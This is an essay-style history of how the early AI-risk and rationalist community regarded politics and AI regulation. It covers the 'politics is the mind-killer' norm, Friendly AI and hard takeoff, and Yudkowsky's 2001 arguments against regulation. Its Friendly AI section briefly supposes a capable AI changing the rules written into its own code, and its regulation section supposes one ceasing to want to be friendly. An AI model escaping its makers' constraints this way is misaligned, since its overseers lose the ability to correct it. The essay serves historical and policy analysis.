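# Early rationalist aversion to politics and government as a remedy for AI risk

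## The early AI-risk community and its three attitudes to politics

The early AI-risk community was a loose network of programmers, philosophers and enthusiasts who argued, from about 2000 to 2015, that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people could cause human extinction. They met mostly online, on the mailing list SL4 and later on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Their main organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity, and their most prominent writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, grew from Yudkowsky's work.

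These people asked little of governments, given what they expected. They wrote essays, raised money for research and for some years planned to build a safe AI themselves. From 2022, many of them began to call for laws and treaties. People dispute whether an aversion to politics had held them back until then, and the dispute is confusing because "aversion to politics" can mean at least three things.

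### People and institutions

The SL4 ("Shock Level Four") mailing list came first. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky held that most people cannot think coherently about future technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and he started the list for those who wanted to discuss the most shocking material. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early subscriber remembers a long argument over whether a machine with general, human-like intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous and eventually convinced the subscriber.

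Yudkowsky, then aged twenty, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 (EA Forum, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). "Singularity" here means the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence through technology. The institute was tiny. Emerson (2004), its new executive director, asked donors in its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, to match $10,000 in gifts, all of it for a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The largest donation in the previous two months was $7,000. In the same issue, Emerson announced a plan to write the world's first artificial general intelligence with a team that had two confirmed members.

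The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before, and the two organizations wanted to avoid confusion (MIRI, 2013). MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described the institute's recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

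Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of human judgement, opened in November 2006. Its leading writers were Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The SL4 subscriber's memoir suggests why somebody worried about AI would take up this subject: by then it had become clear that most people on the list, however convinced of the danger, could not help with the technical problem because of how they reasoned. One exchange frustrated Yudkowsky so much that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In February 2009 he used his Overcoming Bias posts to start a new site, LessWrong, which became the community's main forum and gave it the name outsiders use for it, the "rationalists".

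The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford University, was a close ally of this community. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Overcoming Bias began as part of the institute's outreach. Hanson was an FHI research associate. Bostrom sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, as Wei Dai mentioned in *everything-list and the Singularity*, a message to another mailing list with many of the same readers.

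But FHI's staff were academics and had to publish academic work. In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement; AI became a main topic around 2011. Their first funder, a school within Oxford, pressed them to show how research could change the world and was glad to pay for policy outreach. Sandberg counts policymakers among the groups FHI tried to reach, and in 2017 it set up a programme on the governance of AI. FHI's record is therefore poor evidence of what people at the Singularity Institute thought about governments, even where the same people were involved with both.

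### Friendly AI and hard takeoff

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI whose makers have given it goals that are good for humanity and that stay good. Much of the difficulty is in keeping the goals good, because a machine with access to its own source code might change any rule its programmers wrote into it. Choosing the goals is also a problem. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that Yudkowsky asked the audience at that year's Singularity Summit to imagine the ancient Greeks building an AI and giving it their own values. Such a machine would presumably have vetoed a civilisation that abolished slavery and gave women rights. A short list of commandments would therefore not be enough. The institute made this point about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots in 2004 with a website, "3 Laws Unsafe", timed to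 the release of the film *I, Robot*.

The institute also made Friendly AI a condition of its own plans. Emerson wrote that the institute would not begin a project with a major potential for existential risk (roughly, a risk to humanity's survival) until someone had proved that the net result would be good for everyone, so the theory had to come before the software.

Hard takeoff is a very fast rise of one AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, through improving itself. The reasoning goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so if an intelligent machine is itself technology, it can use its intelligence to make a better version, which is then better at making the next. Whether this loop runs for decades or for days depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how long it takes to carry out. To illustrate the speeds that might be possible,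 Yudkowsky told the 2007 audience that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. If a parliament took one week to respond, such a mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in that time.

Not everyone expected this. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a 2012 LessWrong strategy post, still listed "How hard will a takeoff be?" as an open question. An FHI researcher replied in the comments that colleagues there did not believe a takeoff was inevitable, or that an AI that took off would inevitably take over. They gave separate probabilities, mostly between 20% and 80%, to AI arriving this century, to a takeoff if it did, and to disaster if it took off. The researcher recalled that the combined probability was 10–20%. People at the Singularity Institute were more worried.

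Some also thought time was short. In an early *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* (Singularitarians want to help bring about the singularity), the earliest predictions for a hard takeoff fell between 2005 and 2010, and more cautious ones extended into 2030. Legislation would have looked slow to anyone who took the early dates seriously.

### The transhumanist and libertarian setting

Many members came to AI through transhumanism, which Bostrom (2005) described as a loosely defined movement for understanding and evaluating how technology could enhance the human condition and the human body. Transhumanists hoped for much longer lives and an end to disease, and many of them saw advanced AI as the quickest way to achieve both. In its 2004 bulletin, the institute explained that it worked on AI both because speeding up AI would speed up the singularity and because making AI Friendly would protect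 the singularity's "integrity". The people who thought AI might kill everyone also wanted it soon, which probably made them less likely to ask the state to slow it down.

The setting was libertarian as well. SL4's parent, the Extropians list, was a forum for transhumanists, and Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, named "intricate and anarchocapitalistic ethics" among its favourite subjects. (Anarcho-capitalists think that markets and private contracts could replace the state.) The two groups' chat rooms ran on the same machine, and SL4's chat page noted "considerable overlap" between the people in them. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky called himself in passing a "transhumanist/science-advocate/libertarian". At a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, participants asked, among other things, whether one could do Friendly AI research on a seastead, a settlement at sea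 outside the territory of any state.

Not all members were libertarians, and the institute did not pick its speakers for their politics. At the 2007 summit James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggested treating dangerous AI somewhat like nuclear weapons, perhaps by letting only governments own it. Bailey, who was covering the event for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, replied that governments can themselves be "not-so-smart superhuman psychopaths". He also doubted that anyone could permanently stop people from building AI in secret. If no one could, he concluded, everyone should hope that the Singularity Institute would build Friendly AI first.

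### Three attitudes

Bailey moved from doubting governments to supporting one small charity in three sentences. The move is natural enough, but the doubt does not entail the support. Neither has much to do with a third idea, which LessWrong readers will think of first when they hear that rationalists avoid politics.

One of these attitudes is a norm about how to reason, which discourages political argument. On this view, political subjects make people defend their side instead of looking for the truth, so a group that wants to think clearly should keep such subjects, and needless political examples, out of its discussions. The usual slogan, "politics is the mind-killer", is the title of a 2007 post by Yudkowsky. A person can accept this norm without having an opinion about whether a particular law would work.

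Those who distrusted regulation expected officials to regulate AI badly, and members had argued this in writing by 2001, years before the slogan. This prediction can be tested against evidence, unlike a rule of conversation. It also allows exceptions, since someone can expect a licensing agency to fail but have more confidence in a research grant.

The small-team expectation is that a small group will decide the outcome. If the first AI to take off determines what happens to everyone, what matters most is who builds it and whether they know how to make it Friendly. The 2004 plan for a development team with two confirmed members makes little sense without some such expectation. Yudkowsky later called plans that one sufficiently able and well-funded group can carry out alone "local strategies".

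A person can hold any one of the three attitudes without the other two. Someone who refuses to discuss elections on a forum, having watched too many threads turn into fights, may still campaign for an international treaty on AI. Someone who thinks regulators are hopeless may expect very large companies to build AI, with budgets no group of volunteers could match, and so want to persuade those companies. A third person may be sure that a dozen brilliant engineers will decide everything, and want them to work in a guarded government laboratory.

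Some people held a mix of these views. The FHI researcher who answered the 2012 questions thought attempts to stop the construction of dangerous AI "unlikely to succeed", a view close to distrust of regulation. Yet the same person wanted contact with policymakers and, if possible, priority for military over commercial and academic development of AI, and hoped to help companies make their systems safer. Asked about the seastead, the researcher replied that if governments ever cared enough for the location of the research to matter, a small independent group would probably not be the one to develop AI. J. Storrs Hall, another speaker at the 2007 summit, preferred open source, which requires neither a regulator nor a trusted team, because he thought people would trust an AI more if many outsiders had inspected its code.

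The distinction matters because each attitude would have kept people away from government in a different way and left different evidence. A norm against political argument would have kept people silent on the forum, though perhaps not in private meetings with officials. People who distrusted regulation would have argued against particular proposals. The small-team expectation would have affected budgets and hiring, with money going to research even if nobody objected to regulators.

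### Policy advocacy and the question of delay

Policy advocacy means trying to change laws, treaties or official decisions. It does not include studying policy or privately persuading AI developers. Work called "advocacy" did not always fit this definition. The Singularity Institute had an Advocacy Director, Michael Anissimov, from April 2004, but his duties were to represent it at conferences, do outreach to communities and individuals, and write for a wider audience. *The Singularity Summit 2007*, a press release (Emerson, 2007), gave the institute's long-term goals as research, public understanding and the education of students. None of this was aimed at a legislature. FHI's talks with officials are harder to classify, because whether a briefing was advocacy depends on whether the speaker was asking for a decision or only explaining a subject.

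Whether the three attitudes, together or singly, delayed policy advocacy on AI risk until the 2020s depends on what would have happened without them. They caused a delay only if some people had the means to approach governments earlier and would have done so had they thought differently about politics. Governments need not have been willing to listen, since advocacy can begin years before it succeeds. Showing that members disliked politics and that little advocacy took place is not enough, because the group might have stayed away from legislatures even without that dislike. In 2004 the institute was still raising money for one researcher's salary, and the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded worries about alignment and extinction as "very fringe".

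## The norm that "politics is the mind-killer"

The slogan for the norm against political argument comes from *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a post of about 500 words that Yudkowsky published on Overcoming Bias on 18 February 2007. The title adapts the line "fear is the mind-killer" from *Dune*. Yudkowsky later reused it for a sequence of posts on how politics damages people's sanity, collected on LessWrong's *Politics Is The Mind-Killer* page. Many people know only the slogan, which is much stronger than the post's argument.

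### The argument of the post

Yudkowsky wrote that politics was a matter of life and death for our distant ancestors, because being on the wrong side of an argument could get them killed. Sex, wealth, allies and reputation also depended on it. He argued that human minds evolved to suit those conditions, so people who disagree about the minimum wage still behave as if their lives were at stake.

He then described what this does to reasoning. In his metaphor, political arguments are soldiers. Anyone who has picked a side must support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to help the enemy, because conceding a point feels like stabbing one's own troops in the back. Normally, people who agree with a conclusion can still reject a bad argument for it. In politics they stop doing so. Even scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work may start chanting slogans once a question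 has a Blue and a Green position. (Blue and Green were rival chariot-racing factions in ancient Constantinople, and Yudkowsky used them as stand-ins for modern parties.)

Yudkowsky's main example came from AI research on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. A standard problem in the field is whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, is a pacifist, given the general rules that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. The problem illustrates the difficulty of programming a computer to handle conflicting rules. A nonpolitical example, such as a vegetarian who belongs to a hunting club, would illustrate it equally well. Yudkowsky complained that mentioning Nixon distracts students from the logic and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses. He suspected that whoever chose the example couldn't resist a dig at the other side.

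Yudkowsky therefore advised writers to avoid examples from contemporary politics, if possible, when making a point about science or rationality. If the point was political, Louis XVI was a safer subject than a living president. Writers could still discuss the attempt to ban evolution from schools if that was their topic, but they should not blame the whole Republican Party, since some readers may be Republicans. Yudkowsky added that he was not asking people to be apolitical, or even to adopt Wikipedia's neutral point of view. He called politics an important domain to which people should individually apply their rationality.

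### Three readings

Readers have taken at least three rules from the post: leave out political examples that a point does not need, do not discuss politics (at least on this site), and stay out of political action altogether. Someone following the first rule could still publish a long case for an AI licensing law. The second rule would keep that case off the site but allow its author to send it to a senator, which the third rule would forbid.

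The post clearly supports the rule about examples. It also lends some support to the rule against discussion, because in one awkward sentence Yudkowsky called politics "a terrible domain in which to learn rationality, or discuss rationality" unless everyone taking part is already rational. A careful reader would see this as advice about where to practise rationality, but a hasty one could conclude that politics is off limits until everyone is rational, which will never happen. Nothing in the post discourages political action.

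### Why existential risk went undiscussed

When LessWrong opened in 2009, Yudkowsky banned discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence until the end of April, according to LessWrong's *topic that must not be named*. Members joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and occasionally about "The Institute that Must Not be Named", meaning the Singularity Institute. The ban was probably meant to keep a new site about reasoning from immediately becoming a site about its founder's main cause. It was unrelated to politics, but for roughly the first two months it kept the question of what anyone should do about AI off the community's new forum.

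On 2 May 2009, just after the moratorium ended, a member writing as ciphergoth asked in *The mind-killer* why people on the site said so little about existential risk. Few of them, ciphergoth guessed, would put humanity's chance of surviving the next hundred years above 95%, and plenty might put it below 50%. One explanation was the moratorium, and another was that many members openly said they were not concerned about their contribution to humanity. Politics, ciphergoth thought, was also to blame. Almost anything one could do about existential risk meant changing the decisions of public servants, businesses or large numbers of people, and that led to the kind of online argument everybody was sick of. Ciphergoth wrote that if they couldn't do better than that, all their talk of rationality came down to getting out of bed, solving puzzles and getting laid.

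Hal Finney, a frequent commenter, replied that very few people can cause political change, so the average person gains practically nothing by learning the truth about a political matter. He thought politics was less a mind-killer than a "mind-seducer", a form of entertainment that makes people feel important. Another member answered that existential risk was different because perhaps a few hundred people in the world were seriously working on it, so one more could make a large difference.

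A sceptic then listed policies that he thought had failed to prevent what they were meant to prevent, including the prohibition of alcohol and of drugs. The person defending action on existential risk replied with Pasteur's germ theory and the discovery that doctors should wash their hands, as cases in which small groups of good thinkers had improved the world without much direct involvement in politics. Even this defender was looking for ways to improve the world without relying on government. But one commenter objected that governments distribute a lot of resources, and that getting some of them for existential risk was a perfectly valid aim.

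Few of these replies relied on the argument of the 2007 post. Finney complained that political opinions are useless to most people who hold them, which could be true even if everyone reasoned about politics perfectly. Someone else wanted to keep politics off LessWrong because it would drown out other subjects and attract people who could not discuss it rationally, but also wanted members to take what they had learned into political discussions elsewhere.

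### From advice to taboo

The wording had changed by April 2011, when *[SEQ RERUN] Politics is the Mind-Killer* reprinted a summary from the site's wiki. The summary's advice was to take examples from the distant past "if you must talk about politics" to teach rationality, although Yudkowsky had not written "if you must".

By early 2012 members were defending a norm they knew went beyond the post. In a discussion about opening a separate thread for politics, one supporter of the norm conceded that Yudkowsky had given advice rather than set a policy for the blog, and had never meant to ban the subject. This member worried that people would label each other Blue or Green in the political thread and that the labels would distort discussion and voting on the rest of the site. The norm was supposed to allow exceptions if politics really mattered, and the first example given was a bill in the US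 Congress to regulate research on Friendly AI. An opponent complained that a vocal group treated far more than elections as off limits, including feminism, the purpose of juries, and even the choice between democracy and authoritarianism.

On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia, Reddit and other sites went dark to protest SOPA and PIPA, two American bills against online piracy. LessWrong stayed up, and in *No LessWrong Blackout?* members argued over whether it should have. Hardly anyone in the thread defended the bills. One member was glad the site had not joined in, because a blackout would have set off an ugly dispute and staying out made LessWrong look apolitical. Someone asked what this member would do about an "Exterminate Less Wrong Act of 2012". The member replied that discussion and activism would then be completely appropriate, because they would have a higher expected value than doing nothing.

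Another commenter told American readers to phone, email and write to their representatives at once, and then get back to LessWrong. A third thought that people like them should cooperate on such issues, but somewhere else. These members wanted to keep politics off the site but did not object to its users lobbying.

Others used the slogan more broadly. Yudkowsky had been writing about how people argue, but in 2012 Gene Healy, a vice president of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted him in a newspaper column that criticized politics itself for making people worse. A LessWrong member proudly reported the column in *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*.

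LessWrong eventually applied the taboo by sorting posts. Its *frontpage posting and commenting guidelines*, from September 2017, asked users to keep "hot-button" political issues to a minimum so that they would not crowd out other topics. The site accepts posts on any subject, but keeps those that don't suit the front page as "personal blogposts", which visitors do not see by default. Political posts never disappeared, and *Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity*, posted just before the 2012 American election, got a respectable score. But in 2022 someone asked whether there was any way to post about abortion policy "without getting super downvoted".

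There is less evidence that the slogan kept people out of political action. In 2019 one member wrote that it had put them off politics for years, and that without it they would probably have sought influence over policy in their own field sooner. The member mostly blamed their own careless reading. A commenter replied that very few people had read the post that way, but nobody seems to have counted how many did.

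### Objections to the slogan

Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, collected the main complaints in *Politics is hard mode* (2014). He quoted Miri Mogilevsky, who asked why anyone would single out politics when people form tribes over everything. Psychologists, for example, had recently split into hostile camps over failed replications of well-known studies, with accusations of bullying and witch-hunts. She added that "politics" was a very broad word. Many people would apply it to her talking about what it was like to be a woman at mostly male gatherings, though the men might learn something from hearing it. And since nobody is fully rational, a rule that only rational people may discuss politics leaves everyone to think about it alone, without help from those best able to give it. Mogilevsky thought the post behind the slogan raised lots of great points, but she objected to people who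 threw the slogan at her as if she were a naughty child.

Yudkowsky replied that in many places he should have written "national politics as seen on TV". He referred to the advice to "tug the rope sideways" from Hanson, who compares policy disputes to a tug-of-war in which one more person on either end makes little difference, but someone who pulls the rope sideways meets little resistance. Yudkowsky exempted local matters, where an individual has real influence. Bensinger objected that local disputes can polarise people too. He also pointed out that what people count as political depends on their politics. The status quo tends to seem neutral, while objections to it seem political, so even a moderator who tries to be fair will tend to favour the status quo.

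Bensinger proposed a new slogan, "hard mode", a term from video games. It treats the difficulty of politics as a matter of degree and allows that some people may handle it better than others. It also sounds less like an insult than "mind-killed", which people apply mainly to opponents because they see other people's bias more easily than their own. He was not trying to get members to talk about politics more.

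Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, defended the slogan "politics is the mind-killer" in the comments. He wrote that driving with your eyes closed is also hard mode. A driver who hits a tree learns something, he argued, but a person can reason badly about politics for a lifetime and just conclude that everyone else is wrong. He thought LessWrong was "massively at risk of falling in love with politics" and gave figures from his own blog. In 2014, his median post on race and gender had about 8,000 views. The median for rants he tagged as things he would regret writing was about 16,000, five times that of his posts on rationality. But his ordinary political posts got somewhere over 3,000, not much more than his posts on rationality. The figures are therefore better evidence of readers' interest in conflict than of their interest in policy.

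Bensinger was more worried that LessWrong would look arrogant and drive away people who knew how to handle a public dispute. Alexander replied that he would look for such skills in business managers and sports team captains before people who argue about abortion. Their exchange did not address who should write AI legislation.

Some members made a harsher charge, that the slogan itself stops people from thinking. People can use "You are mind-killed" to dismiss any political claim, true or false, without examining it. Bensinger partly concedes this in the post. One reasonable defence is that a moderator can ask people to take a discussion elsewhere without judging who is right. But that doesn't justify using the slogan as a reason to disbelieve what someone has said.

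Another member objected that it was strange to discuss ethics and "Taking Over The World" and expect never to reach a political controversy. Yudkowsky had proposed that a Friendly AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The member could not see how to build this without some way of counting and weighing different people's values, which is what voting systems do. One participant replied that legislatures would move too slowly to matter. Another suggested discussing the underlying policy without using the vocabulary of existing parties. That seems like a good way to keep tempers down, but the discussion would still be political, because whoever chooses the weights decides whose values count for more.

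### What psychology supports

Yudkowsky called the evolutionary reasons obvious and cited nothing for them. Some evidence suggests that disputes among our ancestors could be deadly. *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (Fry and Söderberg, 2013) examined 148 lethal incidents in 21 societies of nomadic foragers. Lone killers were responsible for more than half. Most of the incidents were accidents, family disputes, personal quarrels or executions by the victim's own group. The executions fit Yudkowsky's picture of people dying because their own group had turned against them. The killings by individuals fit it less well, because a private quarrel over a partner doesn't require defending a faction's arguments. Foragers of recent centuries are also an uncertain guide to people who lived 50,000 years ago.

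A more direct test is whether modern political opinions show traces of ancient fights. *The Ancestral Logic of Politics* (Petersen, Sznycer, Sell and colleagues, 2013) compared men's upper-body strength with their views on redistribution in Argentina, Denmark and the United States. Stronger men were more opposed to redistribution if they were richer and more in favour of it if they were poorer. Since physical strength doesn't win elections, this looks like an old habit of pressing one's own interest when one is strong. *Upper-Body Strength and Political Egalitarianism* (Petersen and Laustsen, 2019) examined 12 samples and found a simpler pattern, in which stronger men were generally more supportive of inequality, though not on every measure. The premise therefore has some support, but results in this area vary from study to study.

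*Keep Your Identity Small* (Graham, 2009) starts from a much simpler observation, that people think they need expertise to have an opinion on the programming language JavaScript, but only strong beliefs to have one on religion or politics. If this is why threads on those subjects go wrong, the advice to keep needless politics out of discussions is still sensible.

The evidence for partisan bias is much better. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants in total. In each experiment, people judged information that was the same except for whether it suited their politics. They rated it more favourably when it did, with an average correlation of about 0.25, and liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. The effect is real but moderate, and falls far short of turning people into zombies.

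Psychologists also disagree about what such experiments measure. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, pointed out that anyone with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it. Most of the experiments cannot distinguish this caution from party loyalty.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) came closer to testing the soldier metaphor in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*. They gave Americans arguments on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that Donald Trump or Joe Biden, whichever led their own party, took the opposite view. Learning the leader's position moved people, often by more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive with that information as without it. If people had to attack every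 argument that helped the enemy, the leader's opposition should have made the arguments less persuasive. However, a survey is calmer than a comment thread, and Yudkowsky was writing about people arguing in front of an audience.

His exception for people who are "already rational" depends on whether reasoning skill protects people from political bias. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave about 1,100 Americans a table of numbers to interpret. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same numbers were about gun control, they did better mainly if the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate partisans were the furthest apart. If that result holds, a forum full of programmers should be an especially bad place for politics. *No Association Between Numerical Ability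 and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) did not find the pattern in a large representative sample. Numerate people were neither more nor less biased than others, which still gives LessWrong's members little reason to consider themselves exempt.

### A minimum wage and a treaty

The norm suits the minimum wage, which was Yudkowsky's own example. American parties have fought over it for decades, and a person's opinion on it is a good clue to how they vote. Economists have studied it extensively, so a forum thread among programmers will add little, and almost nobody on the forum can affect the outcome. Someone who wants to explain confirmation bias would do better with another example, and a general forum loses very little by excluding the topic. An economist who advises a legislature can't avoid it, but Yudkowsky did not suggest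 in the 2007 post that they should.

In 2007, no party had a position on a treaty to limit dangerous AI, so nobody could sort the arguments by political side. A LessWrong defender of the slogan later argued that people have a much better chance of talking sanely about things that conventional politics does not yet care about. Very few people were working on the problem, so a careful contribution could have been worth a lot. For anyone who feared extinction, the treaty was the subject itself rather than a gratuitous example, just as school curricula are directly relevant to a teacher of evolution. Yudkowsky's advice for such cases was to discuss the politics but leave out the insults. He did so that year in "Applause Lights", a post about a call for multinational AI development.

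A rule against all political discussion would have excluded discussion of an AI treaty as well as the minimum wage, though the main reason for the rule hardly applied to a treaty. The questions that needed work were fairly technical, such as how inspectors could detect a hidden project or what would happen if one country refused to sign.

It was also a good time to start. *In Defense of Politics*, another LessWrong post, quotes the economist Milton Friedman as saying that governments change course in a crisis, and that what they do then depends on the ideas that are lying around. Someone therefore has to develop those ideas beforehand. This is a fair answer to the members who said in 2009 that nobody listens to good ideas.

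By 2026 the treaty had become a more partisan issue, closer to the minimum wage. Americans heard proposals to regulate technology companies as left-wing and talk of beating China as right-wing. It had become harder to discuss AI policy without taking a political side, at a time when more of it needed to be discussed.

### The norm as campaign tactics

The 2026 LessWrong post that described this change, *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, gave advice much like Yudkowsky's to a movement that was already lobbying. It asked readers to imagine an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress, and between appearances tweets constantly about zoning reform. Even if her views on zoning are correct, people will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has time for zoning, and will treat it as another political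 cause.

The author calls the idea of the movement leaving politics stupid, since asking governments to regulate computing power or sign treaties is itself political. The post distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It proposes three rules: safety organisations should be formally nonpartisan, people in public roles should keep their other causes to themselves, and the movement should cultivate champions in both parties.

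Like Yudkowsky in the 2007 post, the 2026 author partly wants to avoid driving Republicans away, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky worried that political digs would spoil a group's thinking. The 2026 author is worried about credibility with people who do not already agree, and would ask the astronomer to keep quiet about zoning even if her reasoning about it were flawless.

The main evidence offered is climate change, which became a left-wing issue in America despite a message about saving the planet for everyone's children. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* partly blames activists who took positions on every other cause, but also industries that spent decades and billions on making the issue partisan, and solutions that happened to match what the left already wanted. The industry spending and the left-wing solutions might have been enough by themselves. If so, avoiding other causes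 would not have kept climate change from becoming partisan, and may not keep AI safety from becoming so. A commenter added that left and right are less divided on climate than this account suggests, since almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour action on it.

The sharpest disagreement in the comments was over whether neutrality had already done damage. One commenter thought that people worried about AI had been "allergic to the left" and so had lacked its suspicion of commercial motives. Many went to work for AI companies, which then raced each other. The author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam or concentrates on everyday harms, and that Republicans held power and some, such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, were worried about AI. Another commenter cited Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about many subjects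 without seeming to care any less about the climate. The author saw Stallman as a warning, because he had excellent ideas but kept harming them by the way he communicated.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that some opponents of AI had celebrated, makes nearly the opposite complaint. It argues that a technical community focused on extinction sounded the alarm before it had built a broadly appealing coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. Such a coalition is hard to build under a rule against taking up second causes. A trade union that fears for its members' jobs will probably want some help with jobs before it supports a treaty on superintelligence.

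## Why regulation was expected to fail

The community's written case against regulating AI is older than the mind-killer post. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives a near-book-length account of how to design a Friendly AI, then a chapter on policy. The chapter marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology altogether) with a minus sign and "selective support" (speeding up the technology one prefers) with a plus sign.

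### The case against regulation

Yudkowsky assumed that technology would keep advancing, so people could only choose which changes came first. He wanted Friendly AI to arrive before nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) because he thought a trustworthy AI would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the dangers of AI. He therefore saw slowing AI down as a drawback.

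Yudkowsky expected lawmakers to choose designs that sounded safe. Every proposal he had heard for mandating part of an AI's design involved a supposedly "unbreakable" or "nonremovable" feature, much like Asimov's laws. He thought such rules treated the AI as a prisoner with a natural wish to dominate, although a machine need not have human drives. He argued that if an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, its makers had already lost. Lawmakers who pictured a prisoner would see his own proposals as loopholes. For instance, he wanted the AI to treat its programmers' statements about right and wrong as evidence that might be mistaken, which would sound to those lawmakers like permission to disobey.

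Yudkowsky had almost nothing to check this prediction against in 2001, and was guessing what Congress would do from suggestions he had heard elsewhere. Later legislation has mostly not resembled Asimov's laws. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but does not specify how to design an AI's goals. Such rules may still turn out to be weak.

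Yudkowsky also doubted that a court could tell whether a developer had obeyed. He contrasted AI with nanotechnology, where one of the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines was to encrypt the blueprint inside any self-replicating device so that a copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check that fairly easily. With more trouble, an inspector could check whether an AI project had used certain parts of Yudkowsky's design. But the design also required programmers not to deceive themselves about their reasons for what they told the AI, and he saw no way to verify that. He compared a Friendliness law to a law requiring modular code, meaning code divided into well-separated parts, because programmers who don't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular.

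This premise is mostly about the technology, and it has held up better. Nobody has a test that can certify an AI's goals. But Yudkowsky set a very high bar, because he asked for a law that courts could enforce objectively and that would guarantee a Friendly AI. Building codes don't guarantee that no building will collapse, and they are still worth having. A law can also deal with things that are easier to observe than an AI's motives, such as how much computing power a developer uses or whether it reported an accident. (Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, defended regulation against Yudkowsky in 2003.)

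Yudkowsky also worried that politics would slow progress on his theory. He expected to improve it with time, and thought that if a law favoured any one theory, political influence would replace open argument. He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing. His worry is a good objection to laws that favour one theory, but a much weaker objection to laws that require outside testing, because researchers could still argue about why a system had failed.

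Despite these dangers, he thought one force already favoured safety. The most advanced projects would have the brightest AI researchers, who were also the people most likely to solve the problems of Friendliness. He doubted that a committee unable to solve the problem of AI could solve the problem of Friendliness.

Much of Yudkowsky's case against regulation depends on that empirical bet. Someone can be brilliant at making machines more capable and take no interest in whether they are safe. His own analysis distinguished the intelligence needed to create AI from the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary, so he knew that someone could have the first without the second. He also conceded that if funding mattered much more than talent, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. And he expected growing computing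 power to make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier, until "any good hacker" might manage to build one. The bet was therefore plausible only if somebody built AI early, while it still took genius.

The comparison with a committee is weaker still. Drug regulators rarely invent drugs, but they can tell a company that its trial was too small. Yudkowsky granted a version of this point. He wrote that a review board could do some good even if it understood Friendliness less well than the average researcher, provided at least one leading project was less competent than the board. But he asked how much chaos the board would cause in all the other projects.

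His own account suggests another use for a regulator. If computing power became so plentiful that crude methods worked, a project that skipped Friendliness would finish ahead of the rest. He thought humanity might survive that if there were ten first-rank projects, but not if there were a hundred. A licensing law that only kept the number near ten would then be very valuable, even if the officials who ran it knew nothing about AI.

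### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Relinquishment was a recent proposal when Yudkowsky wrote. In his 2000 Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Governments had developed the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and knowledge alone might be enough to misuse them. Joy thought that defensive shields would come too late or would be as dangerous as the threat. The only realistic alternative he saw was to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

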